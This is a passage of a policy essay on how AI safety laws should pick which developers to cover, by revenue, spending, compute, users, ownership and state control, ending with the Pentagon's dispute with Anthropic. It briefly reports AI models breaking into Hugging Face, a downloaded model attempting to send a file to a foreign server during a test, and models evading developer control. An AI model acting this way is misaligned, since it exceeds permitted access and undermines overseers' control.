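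That answer, like SB 53's affiliate rule, doesn't cover independent firms. One firm could do the initial training, another could generate data, and a third could do the reinforcement learning, and each might truthfully report spending less than $1 billion.

The other objection is that models well behind the frontier may become dangerous too. Many developers may be able to build a model that helps people make biological weapons, and most of them would spend far less than $1 billion a year. Ball and Ramakrishnan write that they "do not have any very good answer" for how to regulate these systems.

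They suggest that if only a manageable number of firms could build such models, a separate developer-based law might cover them, but they doubt the number would stay manageable for long. They think strict limits on who may possess or use powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might fail without close cooperation between countries. They are more confident about spending heavily to protect critical infrastructure, partly by using frontier models for defence. They also argue that the biggest developers would still need their own rules, because the most advanced systems would pose risks that older ones don't.

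This gap is serious because it is the case that matters most to people who want equal rules for equal danger. A threshold can be sensible on average and still exempt the firm that causes the next crisis. Banking has had the same problem. In 2018 Congress raised the asset threshold for the strictest supervision from $50 billion to $250 billion. Silicon Valley Bank was below the new threshold, with about $209 billion, when it failed in March 2023, and the authorities were worried enough about other banks to guarantee all of its deposits.

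### Ways to measure size

Revenue is the simplest measure, since most companies already have to calculate it for tax. *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-Based Thresholds*, published by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, favours revenue over training cost because several organisations may now train a model in stages, which makes it hard to say whose costs should count. The firm has an interest in the choice of measure because it invests in start-ups, which often raise and spend large sums long before they sell much.

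A revenue test misses the start-up described earlier, which has raised $3 billion and sells nothing. It also covers a retailer with $20 billion in sales that trains one model. Counting only revenue from AI would exclude the retailer, but someone would then have to decide how much of a search company's or a car maker's income comes from AI.

A threshold based on **research spending** covers the start-up once it spends more than $1 billion in a year, and it doesn't count the retailer's shop sales. But a developer could build several models that California counts as frontier models and stay below the threshold. At the rental price used earlier, 10^26 operations cost about $56 million, so $1 billion would pay for about 18 training runs of that size. The real number would be lower because frontier developers also pay for salaries, experiments and much larger runs.

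A developer's measured spending also depends on which costs are counted. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) warns that developers can keep a substantial part of their work out of oversight if they may count only the final training run and leave out repeated computation and abandoned versions. The paper also recommends counting data preparation and the teacher models used in distillation. A law would also need a rule for computing power that a developer gets without paying cash, for instance from a cloud company in exchange for shares or from a ministry.

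**Compute spending** leaves out salaries and offices, so it is closer to what makes a model powerful. California's vetoed SB 1047 and the original version of New York's RAISE Act both used a $100 million threshold. A June 2025 commentary from the Institute for Law & AI argued in their defense that very few start-ups have computing budgets that large, and those that do can probably afford to write and follow a safety plan. At the price given above, however, a $100 million threshold would cover neither a single run of 10^26 operations nor the small firm's distillation project.

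**The number of users** measures how many people a failure could affect. The EU already places extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Ball and Ramakrishnan also worry that an attack on a system used by hundreds of millions of people could do great harm even if the model could not cause a catastrophe by itself, and this measure would cover such systems. But a secret model has no outside users, so the measure would exempt the developers that critics of secrecy object to. A developer that publishes its weights may also not know how many people use them.

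The table applies one version of each test to four hypothetical developers.

| Developer | Revenue over $500 million | AI research spending over $1 billion a year | Training compute spending over $100 million a year | 45 million monthly users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up with no revenue that spends $1.2 billion a year, half of it on training compute | No | Yes | Yes | Only if its free preview is very popular |
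| Retailer with $20 billion in sales that trains one model for $150 million, for its own staff | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Open-weights laboratory with no revenue and a $300 million budget, $120 million of it for training compute | No | No | Yes | Perhaps, but nobody can count them |
| Small firm that distils a strong model for $500,000 | No | No | No | Only if the product is very popular |

### The California report's advice

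Bommasani and colleagues published their report three weeks before Ball and Ramakrishnan's paper and seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They call generic developer-level thresholds "generally undesirable" in AI at present, because of cases like DeepSeek and big companies from other industries.

Bommasani and colleagues mainly advise legislators to choose a measure that fits the purpose of the law. Headcount or revenue is a sensible measure if the aim is to protect start-ups. If legislators want to prevent the misuse of dangerous abilities, they should look at how a model performs in tests of those abilities, and if they fear large-scale disruption, at how widely people use it. The researchers think the last two measures are promising for safety rules but not yet practical, partly because nobody has settled which tests to trust. They also want officials to be able to replace a measure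 that stops working, not just adjust its threshold.

The disagreement with Ball and Ramakrishnan is smaller than it looks. They warn about customary measures of size, such as headcount, that take no account of the AI industry. Spending on AI research is specific to AI, so using it as the measure largely avoids the problem of big companies in other industries, though not the problem of DeepSeek.

California then enacted a revenue threshold anyway. By the report's principle, this was a reasonable way to spare smaller companies, the legislature's stated purpose for it. But it is a poor way to identify the models most likely to cause a catastrophe, which is the Act's other concern.

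### What the leading developers ask for

The Advanced AI Framework (Anthropic, 2026), a proposal published in June, would apply to a developer that trains models with more than 10^25 operations and also either earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research. The start-up in the table would have to comply because of its spending, whereas the FRONTIER Act's upper tiers would exclude it because they require both revenue and spending. Covered developers would publish a safety framework and a risk report every six months, protect their models against theft, and let an independent evaluator review their claims. A developer below both financial thresholds would have none of these duties. Anthropic wants an agency to review the criteria at least once a year, and accepts that a capability threshold may make sense as dangerous models become cheaper to train.

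OpenAI also favours a narrow scope. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (OpenAI 2026), also from June, proposes yearly outside audits of "large frontier developers" and CAISI testing before release for only the most capable models. In September the company's head of global affairs called for compulsory national rules in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane 2026). Lehane wrote that frontier safety requirements should apply to "the handful of well-resourced laboratories" building the most capable systems, and exempted start-ups, small developers and researchers "operating nowhere near the frontier". It is unclear how this would apply to a start-up near the frontier. Lehane also predicts that models from around the world, including open ones, will increasingly approach today's frontier and become widely available. If that happens, rules for a handful of laboratories will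 leave out many systems as capable as those that worry OpenAI now.

Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) sets no threshold for company size. It recommends a regulatory body funded by the industry and overseen by a federal agency. Any company that had developed a frontier model would become a member and, at least at first, have a yearly audit of whether it followed its own safety procedures. The 10^26 figure would be used only until experts had written a test of whether a model could meaningfully help with cyberattacks or with weapons such as biological ones. A start-up whose model had those capabilities would therefore be audited on the same terms as Google. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) likewise defines the frontier by performance, as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best, so a developer's size or wealth does not determine whether it is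 included.

The idea has some political support. Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, published a similar plan in July, based on the body that oversees American stockbrokers. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy cite a Bloomberg report that the White House was reviewing a proposal of the same kind.

All three companies have an interest in the outcome. Each would fall under its own proposal, but a company can benefit from rules that it already follows and its competitors don't. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* notes that well-resourced laboratories already do the things on OpenAI's list, while a smaller company might have to "build a department" to comply. A high spending threshold reduces this worry, but Google's plan lacks one and would put the same audits on Google's smallest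 frontier competitors. Google would also give companies seats on the regulator's board, alongside independent directors.

Some groups with no model to sell also prefer a narrow law, so the companies' self-interest doesn't fully explain that preference. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, published a stricter plan, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, in August 2026. It would cover developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using 10^26 operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. ARI also expects it to cover a handful of companies.

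### Light duties for many, heavy duties for a few

A law can impose inexpensive duties on every frontier developer and reserve the expensive ones for the largest, as California's law and the FRONTIER Act partly do. American banks are regulated this way too, and even the smallest needs a charter and has to let examiners in.

Incident reporting is a suitable duty for the lower tier. It burdens a developer only when something has gone wrong, as Bommasani and colleagues point out, and the law can require less paperwork for minor incidents. Protecting whistleblowers is also a light burden, since it mostly means not punishing them.

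Another candidate is the registration scheme that Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly first proposed in 2023, and that Hadfield (2026) describes in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*. Before offering a frontier model in a country, a developer would tell the government in confidence about the model's size, its training data, its known risks and the tests the developer had run. The developer would not have to run any particular test or meet any standard. Hadfield thinks registration should ideally not be a major burden on developers, "large or small". The threshold was initially set just above GPT-4, the largest model available at the time, because governments knew least about the models that would come next. Hadfield does not claim that models became dangerous at that size.

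The scheme could also give the government some power over a small developer without making the developer pay for audits. Commercial customers would have to check that a model was registered, much as employers check that someone is allowed to work. If officials discovered a serious danger, they could suspend the registration and cut the model off from lawful business customers. But the scheme does little about a developer that doesn't offer its model to others, because the duty to register applies to those who want to deploy a model in the country.

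The upper tier could be far more demanding. In ARI's plan, a government team would examine each covered developer continuously, as the Federal Reserve does with the largest banks. The developer would report every quarter on how far AI had taken over its research, and would report any material change within four business days of discovering it. A company with thousands of employees could assign a department to these duties, while a start-up of 20 people might have to stop much of its other work to meet them.

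A weakness of grading duties by cost is that some expensive duties matter whatever the developer's size. A developer that tests a model capable of breaking into computers needs a secure test environment whether it has 20 employees or 20,000. Incident reporting also costs more than it appears to, because a developer can report only what it notices. Bommasani and colleagues warn that organisations must be equipped to monitor for the events they have to report, and that compliance with compulsory reporting has been low in some other fields, such as vaccine safety. Even OpenAI, which has far more staff and money than a start-up, learned that its models had broken into Hugging Face only after Hugging Face announced the intrusion.

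## The view that rules on developers protect the largest firms

Some investors and free-market writers think that almost any duty on AI developers, however well meant, would leave the technology in fewer hands. They share the worry about concentrated power that leads others to call for regulation. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and President Trump's former adviser on AI, wrote that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks frontier AI is too powerful to distribute, whereas "we believe it is too powerful to centralize" (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*).

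In *The Little Tech Agenda*, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) called bad government policy the greatest threat to technology start-ups, or "Little Tech". They described companies that reach the top and then lobby for laws that newcomers cannot afford to follow, in order to "pull the rope ladder up behind them". Economists call this regulatory capture, in which regulation ends up serving the industry it is supposed to control. In 1971, George Stigler made the classic argument that industries often seek regulation because it keeps competitors out. Andreessen and Horowitz said that their firm, a16z, would support or oppose politicians on this issue alone, regardless of party.

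### How a safety rule could entrench the leaders

Supporters of this view argue that the fixed costs of compliance weigh more heavily on small firms. In a16z's *What Counts as an AI Startup?*, Guido Appenzeller, who invests in AI start-ups for the firm, says that such a company may have only seven people, most of them with doctorates in computer science. They spend much of their money on computing, and none of them knows how to write an impact report. Hiring two people for compliance would increase the company's staff by 29%, while a company of 5,000 could hire 50 and grow by only 1%. According to Axios' *Little tech counters AI transparency mandates* (2025), a16z has called compulsory disclosure "extraordinarily expensive" for start-ups, since a company can face penalties for mistakes. a16z also argues that an unduly burdensome duty to disclose may violate the constitutional right to free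 speech.

Delay could hurt a small developer more than paperwork would. amuseonx, a conservative newsletter, describes a hypothetical system in which only three firms qualify as inspectors and every appointment takes nine months, so the shortage acts as a ban. It also warns that a small developer might not survive an order to stop development, because its investors and engineers would leave before the case ended. The FRONTIER Act would require only the top tier of developers to retain a licensed verification organisation. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum post, puts that tier at roughly five companies. A shortage of these organisations would therefore not delay start-ups directly, though the bill's emergency orders could stop any frontier developer.

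Established companies also help to write the rules. Officials who know little about AI ask the companies that know most, and what those companies already do can easily become the legal standard without any conspiracy. According to the newsletter amuseonx, Joshua Levine treated audits and impact assessments as natural places for regulatory capture in a 2025 study for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. The newsletter also reports that the conservative Heritage Foundation warned of a centralised partnership between the government and a handful of frontier companies, sold to the public as safety. Vice President Vance said in September 2026 that he was uneasy that frontier companies were the ones asking for rules.

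A threshold that exempts start-ups today may not exempt them for long. In 2023, the campaign group Pause AI proposed requiring government approval for any model with more than a billion parameters. As a16z pointed out, that threshold would have covered most commercial models by May 2025. Appenzeller calls any number in a statute "a time bomb". He estimates that AI chips went from about 4 trillion to 4 quadrillion operations a second in ten years. At the higher speed, one chip running continuously would take nearly 800 years to perform 10^26 operations, California's threshold for a frontier model. After another thousandfold gain, it would take less than ten months, and a hobbyist could train such a model at home.

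Legislators can also shrink an exemption deliberately. In SB 53, the California legislature found that smaller companies' models may need further legislation, and the Illinois General Assembly used nearly the same words in a bill. Once a state has an office to receive reports and a definition of who must send them, it can include more companies just by amending the law.

a16z wants start-ups to compete at the frontier, so even a permanent exemption for developers behind it would not satisfy the firm. Appenzeller says that a couple of doctoral students can sometimes raise more than $100 million, enough to train what some people would call a frontier model. OpenAI has proposed exempting start-ups "operating nowhere near the frontier", but such a company would lose that exemption once it became a threat to OpenAI.

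### Policing uses and encouraging competitors

a16z does want some regulation. Perault (2025), in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, argues that the law should punish people who do harm with AI, just as it punishes someone who attacks another person with a hammer without regulating how companies make hammers. He notes that the developers of the protocols behind websites and email had no special duties, yet anyone who used them to break the law was still liable. Laws on fraud, civil rights and unfair business practices already apply when someone uses AI, though prosecutors may need more technical training.

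a16z's *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* goes further and accepts a short public disclosure for base models, the general models on which others build. The developer would say who built the model, when it came out, what period its training data covers, what it is for, which languages it supports and on what terms people may use it. Less powerful models would be exempt. This is close to the basic report that California already requires from every frontier developer. The plan also suggests that a federal office could test for dangerous capabilities, including the ability to evade human control. It leaves out the safety frameworks and published risk assessments that California requires of large developers.

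Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that rules on use can be as burdensome as rules on models, and often much more so. They cite the EU's AI Act and the American state bills that followed it. A rule about hiring software, for example, could affect thousands of employers, whereas only a few companies train frontier models. Those employers might stop buying AI to avoid the compliance costs, which would hurt developers too. This is a strong reply to anyone who proposes new rules for each use of AI, but a weaker one to Perault, who mainly wants governments to enforce existing laws.

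Perault's approach works less well for accidents inside a developer, because police and courts can do little about a dangerous model that the developer keeps to itself. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, there was no criminal customer to prosecute. American computer-crime law generally requires intent, and OpenAI had meant to keep the models off the internet. Hugging Face could perhaps have sued, but a lawsuit could have revealed the models' existence only after the break-in.

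Supporters of this view propose competition as the remedy for concentrated power. Jennifer Huddleston, a Cato scholar, warned Congress in April 2025 against treating the early leaders in AI as permanent monopolists, according to amuseonx. A plan from a16z would create a national institute to give start-ups and researchers access to computing, data and testing tools. Open weights also help, because a newcomer can build on another developer's model instead of paying for the initial training. Appenzeller says that fear of lawsuits has slowed the release of open models in the United States. Some of the best now come from China, he says, and an American rule would not stop criminals from downloading those models.

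Amodei thinks AI tends to concentrate economic power because training and running powerful models takes so much computing. He thinks open weights only partly solve this, since somebody still has to pay for the chips. If he is right, a few companies will lead with or without regulation, and a safety rule for those companies does little extra damage to competition. If compliance is a larger obstacle than the price of chips, Sacks has the better argument. Kahn sides with Amodei, pointing out that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food-safety rules. But an audit would presumably take a far larger share of a seven-person AI company's budget than a kitchen inspection takes of a restaurant's.

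Competition also addresses concentrated power better than it addresses hidden dangers. Rivals keep secrets from one another, so adding more companies does not let the public see what any of them is doing. And if Musk's 2017 argument is right, competition makes companies reluctant to pause and check that their systems are safe.

### Anthropic's draft bill

Sacks had made the capture argument against Anthropic since at least October 2025, when he accused it of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, reports that he also held the company mainly responsible for state regulation that he said was hurting start-ups. Anthropic had endorsed SB 53 the month before. According to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark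 replied that simple rules with thresholds to protect start-ups could benefit everyone.

A year later, on 16 October 2026, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the bill would require developers to test their frontier models, disclose the results and let independent evaluators examine the models. The Commerce Department could ask a federal judge to halt a model, but only if there were a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm on the scale that SB 53 calls catastrophic. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. No other federal agency could suspend a model, and the bill would override some state laws.

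Sacks objected the next day to the bill's compute threshold of 10^25 operations. In a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he accepted that some of the ideas could be reasonable for "true frontier companies", but predicted that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". The threshold is a tenth of the one in SB 53. At the rental price used earlier, a training run of 10^25 operations costs about $5.6 million, which many start-ups can already afford. If the price of computing halved every two years, the same run would cost about $1 million in five years.

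Sacks's prediction depends on whether the bill also has a financial threshold. Anthropic's June framework has one, based on either inflation-adjusted AI revenue or research spending. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, attributes this threshold to the framework but does not specify whether the bill includes it. An Anthropic spokesperson said that the bill represents the framework's proposals, so it plausibly includes the threshold. If it does, a start-up could train a $5.6 million model and remain exempt until it became a very large business. If it does not, Sacks has a serious point, and the bill is hard to reconcile with Amodei's statement in August that Anthropic tries to favour smaller competitors.

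Safety advocates attacked the same draft for being too weak. Hashim (2026) complained in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that evaluators would need no licence and could certify themselves. To stop a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a court that would not defer to its judgement and would have to consider the harm to the developer. The department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who thought the bill "pretty reasonable" overall, warned that auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Ketan Ramakrishnan, Ball's co-author, called the bill "astonishingly bad", according to Mowshowitz.

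These critics want evaluators to be licensed, which would prevent the worst audits but could also create the shortage of inspectors that amuseonx warns about. Congress could reduce that risk by licensing evaluators on demonstrated skill and publishing their waiting times, as the newsletter suggests.

Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic was less worried about the government's ability to restrain everyone than about the government restraining Anthropic. The company had some reason to be afraid, since the federal government had forced it in June to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. On this reading, an incumbent is still writing rules in its own interest, but the bill is a weak law that blocks stronger ones, which would leave the public less protected without doing much to keep start-ups out.

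Anthropic soon promised changes. Its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough", as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Cimino also defended parts of the draft. Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that the draft's risk thresholds came from California law, and that a court could halt a lab's internal use of a dangerous model as well as a public release.

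### How far exemptions answer the worry

The record on exemptions is mixed, although the capture argument predicts that they will shrink. California's legislature raised the revenue threshold in SB 53 fivefold before the bill became law, while New York later dropped the minimum computing cost from its law. Both laws are too recent to show what legislators will do once the rules have been in force for several years.

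a16z argues that even California's threshold is too low, citing a company that reached annualised revenue of $500 million in about 15 months with few employees. It says SB 53 would put this company in the same category as Google. That is true only if the company has also trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, and California counts revenue actually received in the previous calendar year, not a recent month's sales multiplied by twelve. A company with that much revenue can also afford lawyers, which is a16z's own reason for preferring revenue thresholds.

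Raising the threshold far enough to satisfy a16z could defeat the purpose of the law. The firm says the $100 billion revenue threshold in a Texas proposal would probably still separate start-ups from larger companies. Kahn reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue was $65 billion in August 2026, so that threshold would have exempted one of the leading frontier developers.

### Large companies on both sides

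Several of the largest companies have spent money to oppose regulation, though they ought to support it if it protects them. A journalist quoted by Mowshowitz says Meta put $65 million into politics for the 2026 midterm elections as part of a campaign against AI regulation, then withdrew $25 million. By October 2025, Silicon Valley companies had given more than $100 million to new super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections, according to Gizmodo's *Trump AI czar is trying to take down Anthropic AI*. The Senate Commerce Committee's *List of Supporting Organizations*, apparently for a proposed pause on state AI laws in 2025, also includes Google and Meta, along with a16z, Cato and Sacks.

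Ithildin's *Andreessen Horowitz* reports that one of the super PACs, Leading the Future, had reached $125 million by the end of 2025, though it mistakenly describes the group as favouring regulation. Andreessen and Horowitz each contributed $12.5 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also donated. Yet by September 2026 OpenAI's lobbyists were backing provisions of the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic, which has asked for regulation more consistently, spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Mother Jones' *Anthropic's AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026).

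This spending is good evidence against the claim that the largest companies all expect to gain from regulation. But a company may still support a rule it already follows and oppose one that would burden it. Investors also have influence over AI policy. Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen Horowitz’s Rising Influence Over Trump-Era AI Policy* (2026) reports that a16z is regularly the first outside group senior White House officials call when considering moves that could affect technology companies' AI plans. An exemption that a16z helped to write for the companies it invests in could also result from regulatory capture.

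## The view that ownership and control should change the rules

Rules based on size treat two developers with the same revenue and similar models alike, but many people would treat them differently depending on who controls them. They trust a charity more than a company with impatient shareholders, or an American company more than a Chinese one, and they think a democracy's armed forces shouldn't have to publish what their AI can do.

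### Charities and public benefit corporations

Directors of an ordinary American company mostly have to look after its shareholders' financial interests. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave the example of Elon Musk's bid for Twitter in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, an Associated Press article published by Boston 25 News. He said the price was so high that Twitter's directors would have breached their duties by refusing it, even if they had thought Musk was the wrong person to police public debate. The directors of a public benefit corporation, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, must also weigh a public purpose named in its charter and the interests of people the company affects. The argument for trusting these companies more is that their directors may lawfully delay a profitable release for the public's sake.

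Delaware law, which governs both companies, makes this duty hard to enforce. Only shareholders can sue over how the directors strike the balance, so someone harmed by a company's models cannot sue on this ground. Shareholders who sue must own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. Each company must also report to its shareholders on its public benefit at least every two years.

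OpenAI also has a charity, the OpenAI Foundation, that appoints the company's board. The foundation owns 26% of the company and Microsoft owns 27%, but only the foundation has this power, according to *Who Owns ChatGPT?* (Pritchard, 2026). American charities answer to state attorneys general, who can act if a charity neglects its purpose. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, used his authority over charities when OpenAI restructured in 2025. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (California Attorney General, 2025), he announced concessions on safety and on the use of charitable assets. Under the agreement, a committee of the foundation can stop the company from releasing a model.

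The OpenAI Report Card (2026), a critical review of the agreement's first year, objects that the foundation and the company have almost the same directors. Only two of the foundation's 11 directors are not on the company's board. The safety researcher Paul Christiano became the second in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline for having two. A director who has approved a risky release for the company is unlikely to object to it on behalf of the foundation.

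Anthropic relies on a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five trustees hold a special share that pays them nothing but lets them elect directors. In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (Anthropic, 2026), filed before selling shares to the public, the company says that the trust generally elects a majority of the board. The Associated Press describes a weaker arrangement. The trust elects three of the seven directors, and the other shareholders elect three. The trust nominates the seventh, but a board committee that the founders will probably control must approve the appointment and any removal. The trust is therefore guaranteed only three seats, one short of a majority.

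The seven founders jointly hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. The trust cannot dismiss the chief executive directly (NDTV Profit, *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*), and Mowshowitz concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. In early October, before the filing, loops (2026) noted in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that the agreement governing the trust was not public.

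Anthropic's structure protects its leaders from investors, but gives everyone else much less protection from those leaders. It supports the claim about shareholder pressure, since outside investors could hardly force the founders to release a model. But Anthropic also faces commercial pressure from its computing commitments. Mowshowitz puts these at roughly $800 billion, and the company has to earn that money whoever controls the votes. In their June 2026 proposals, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic asked for lighter rules on the basis of its legal form.

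### What a listed company has to disclose

Before selling shares to the American public, a company must file a prospectus. It must then publish accounts every quarter and report major events within days, and investors can sue if the prospectus misleads them about something important. A private company can raise billions with only a short notice to the regulator. The argument is that listed developers already owe the public some of the openness critics want, so the law should concentrate on private ones. Gadinis expects Anthropic to disclose much more now that investors can question it, and thinks this could matter as much as its Long-Term Benefit Trust.

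Anthropic filed its prospectus on 26 October 2026 and joined Nasdaq on 19 November, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of the year and a contract to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon. Most of the loss reflected the rising value of notes Anthropic had issued to investors. In the prospectus, Anthropic also cites its recent cybersecurity incidents as an example of what autonomous AI can do. In Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic's central plan is to use AI to improve AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if this plan fails. People who object to secret development would want to know that, and a private company would not have had to publish it.

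Anthropic's prospectus has 69,800 words on risk, about 30% of the whole. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the prospectus covers harms to other people only as possible costs to Anthropic. It mentions overreliance on AI once and never mentions the loss of human skills. Chakravorti, a business dean at Tufts University, wants a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", that would explain, among other things, who checks the AI's work and whether they have the time and authority to overrule it.

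This gap comes from the legal test. A company must disclose what a reasonable investor would think important, so a company as large as Google might not have to disclose a dangerous research model that is a tiny part of its business. Listed companies must also report cybersecurity incidents within four business days of judging them important to investors. That rule concerns a company's own systems and data, so it probably would not cover a model that breaks into someone else's.

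The securities regulator doesn't vouch for a prospectus either, as the cover of Anthropic's states. A stock market listing can also make a company less candid. Anthropic warns investors that people may use its public statements about AI risks against it in court, so a cautious lawyer has reason to recommend making fewer of them.

### Publicly owned laboratories

A public laboratory has no shareholders, and voters can replace the politicians in charge of it. Ganesh Sitaraman and Alex Pascal argued in 2024 that the US government should build and run its own AI systems, partly to have its own experts and depend less on a few contractors. Others propose an international laboratory modelled on CERN, the European centre for particle physics. CERN's founding convention bars it from military work and requires it to make its results generally available.

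A small version of this already exists. In September 2025, two Swiss public universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a language model, with its weights, its training code and the means to reconstruct its training data. Apertus has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which took about 6.3 × 10^24 operations by the formula given earlier. That is below even Europe's threshold for systemic risk, so we can't infer from Apertus whether a public laboratory would be equally open about a model that other governments wanted to steal.

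In November 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended something quite different, a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach human-level AI first. Both a CERN-style project and a Manhattan Project would spend public money, but voters could supervise only the CERN-style one. A law that gave "public laboratories" lighter duties would cover both, unless it also required them to publish their work or open it to inspection.

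### Developers that answer to a rival state

The case for stricter rules on foreign developers is that a hostile government might be able to give them orders. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires Chinese organisations to assist state intelligence work. A Chinese developer might sincerely promise to keep users' data private and still be unable to refuse a request from its government.

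Several governments have acted on this worry. In early 2025, Australia, Taiwan and some American states banned the Chinese company DeepSeek's app from government devices. The No Adversarial AI Act, introduced in Congress that June, would keep federal agencies from using AI made by companies in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. These measures mostly limit what public employees may use. They don't impose safety duties on the foreign developer, and an American regulator would struggle to enforce such duties.

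The risk depends on how people use the model as well as on who made it. When someone uses DeepSeek's app, the company receives whatever they type. If they download the weights and run the model on their own computer, no data has to leave that computer. A downloaded model could still have hidden behaviour, which is a greater risk if it can use the internet. In October 2026 the Canadian developer Cohere said that Alibaba's Qwen3.8 had tried to send a file to a server in Beijing during a closed test, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. Cohere competes with Alibaba, and a single attempt doesn't show intent, but the report is a reason to test downloaded models before connecting them to anything important.

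Outsiders can often check whether a developer is under foreign control, which makes control a better basis for a rule than the developer's values. Foreign control is also clearly linked to the risk of espionage or sabotage by another state, but much less to other risks. For example, being developed in China does not by itself make a model more likely than an American one to help a lone criminal.

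### Exempting governments and armed forces

Military AI is largely outside the laws described earlier. Publishing what a military model can do would help an enemy prepare for it, and an outside regulator could delay decisions during a war. Armed forces also have their own overseers, including elected leaders, legislative committees and military courts. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, makes a broader argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. Its lawyer Joel Thayer thinks officials accountable to the public, rather than profit-seeking corporations, should set the terms of war.

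The main objection is that the fear of concentrated power applies most of all to states, which already command the police and army that a company would have to overcome. In a January 2026 essay, Amodei called for firm limits on democracies' own use of AI. He told the Pentagon that AI makes new kinds of surveillance possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". For example, an agency may already be allowed to read public posts or buy records of people's movements, but it never had enough staff to combine this information for every citizen. AI might make that possible, in which case a promise to use AI only lawfully would give citizens little protection.

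A company that refuses to supply such a system provides some protection, but then a few executives decide what a government may do. People who fear concentrated power have reason to dislike that too. Congress could write the limits into law, so that neither the Pentagon nor a supplier made the final decision.

AI systems that are exempt from publication requirements can still be inspected. In 1988 Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an independent body whose staff can examine most American nuclear weapons sites. The Secretary of Energy may reject the board's recommendations but has to give reasons. A similar board could examine military AI without showing it to the public.

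### The Pentagon's case against Anthropic

The main argument against laws that let officials judge developers by who they are is that officials can use them to punish critics and reward friends. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon has become the test case.

American defence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He threatened either to declare the company a supply-chain risk or to invoke the Defense Production Act, which would have treated it as essential to national security, and compel it to supply Claude without restrictions.

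Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company, and in March he issued formal designations under two statutes. The facts of the dispute are in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) by Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco.

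The government stated its reasons in a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief. He warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and wrote that the company had asked for a role in approving operations. He later said he was referring to a meeting at which Anthropic said the Pentagon would have to call it for permission to cross one of its limits. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in an operation, and that the company had become hostile in the press. In court, Anthropic showed that it cannot alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has it. Neither side disputes that Amodei had told the Pentagon he had no objection to the operation its executive had questioned.

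The two courts that have ruled disagreed. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* compares the laws involved.

| | San Francisco court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit appeals court, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Section 3252, on military purchasing | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can be a risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that party might do | Sabotage, maliciously add a function or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously add a function or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
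| Is a bad motive necessary? | Yes | No |
| Did the Pentagon retaliate for speech? | Yes | No, it acted on a contract dispute |
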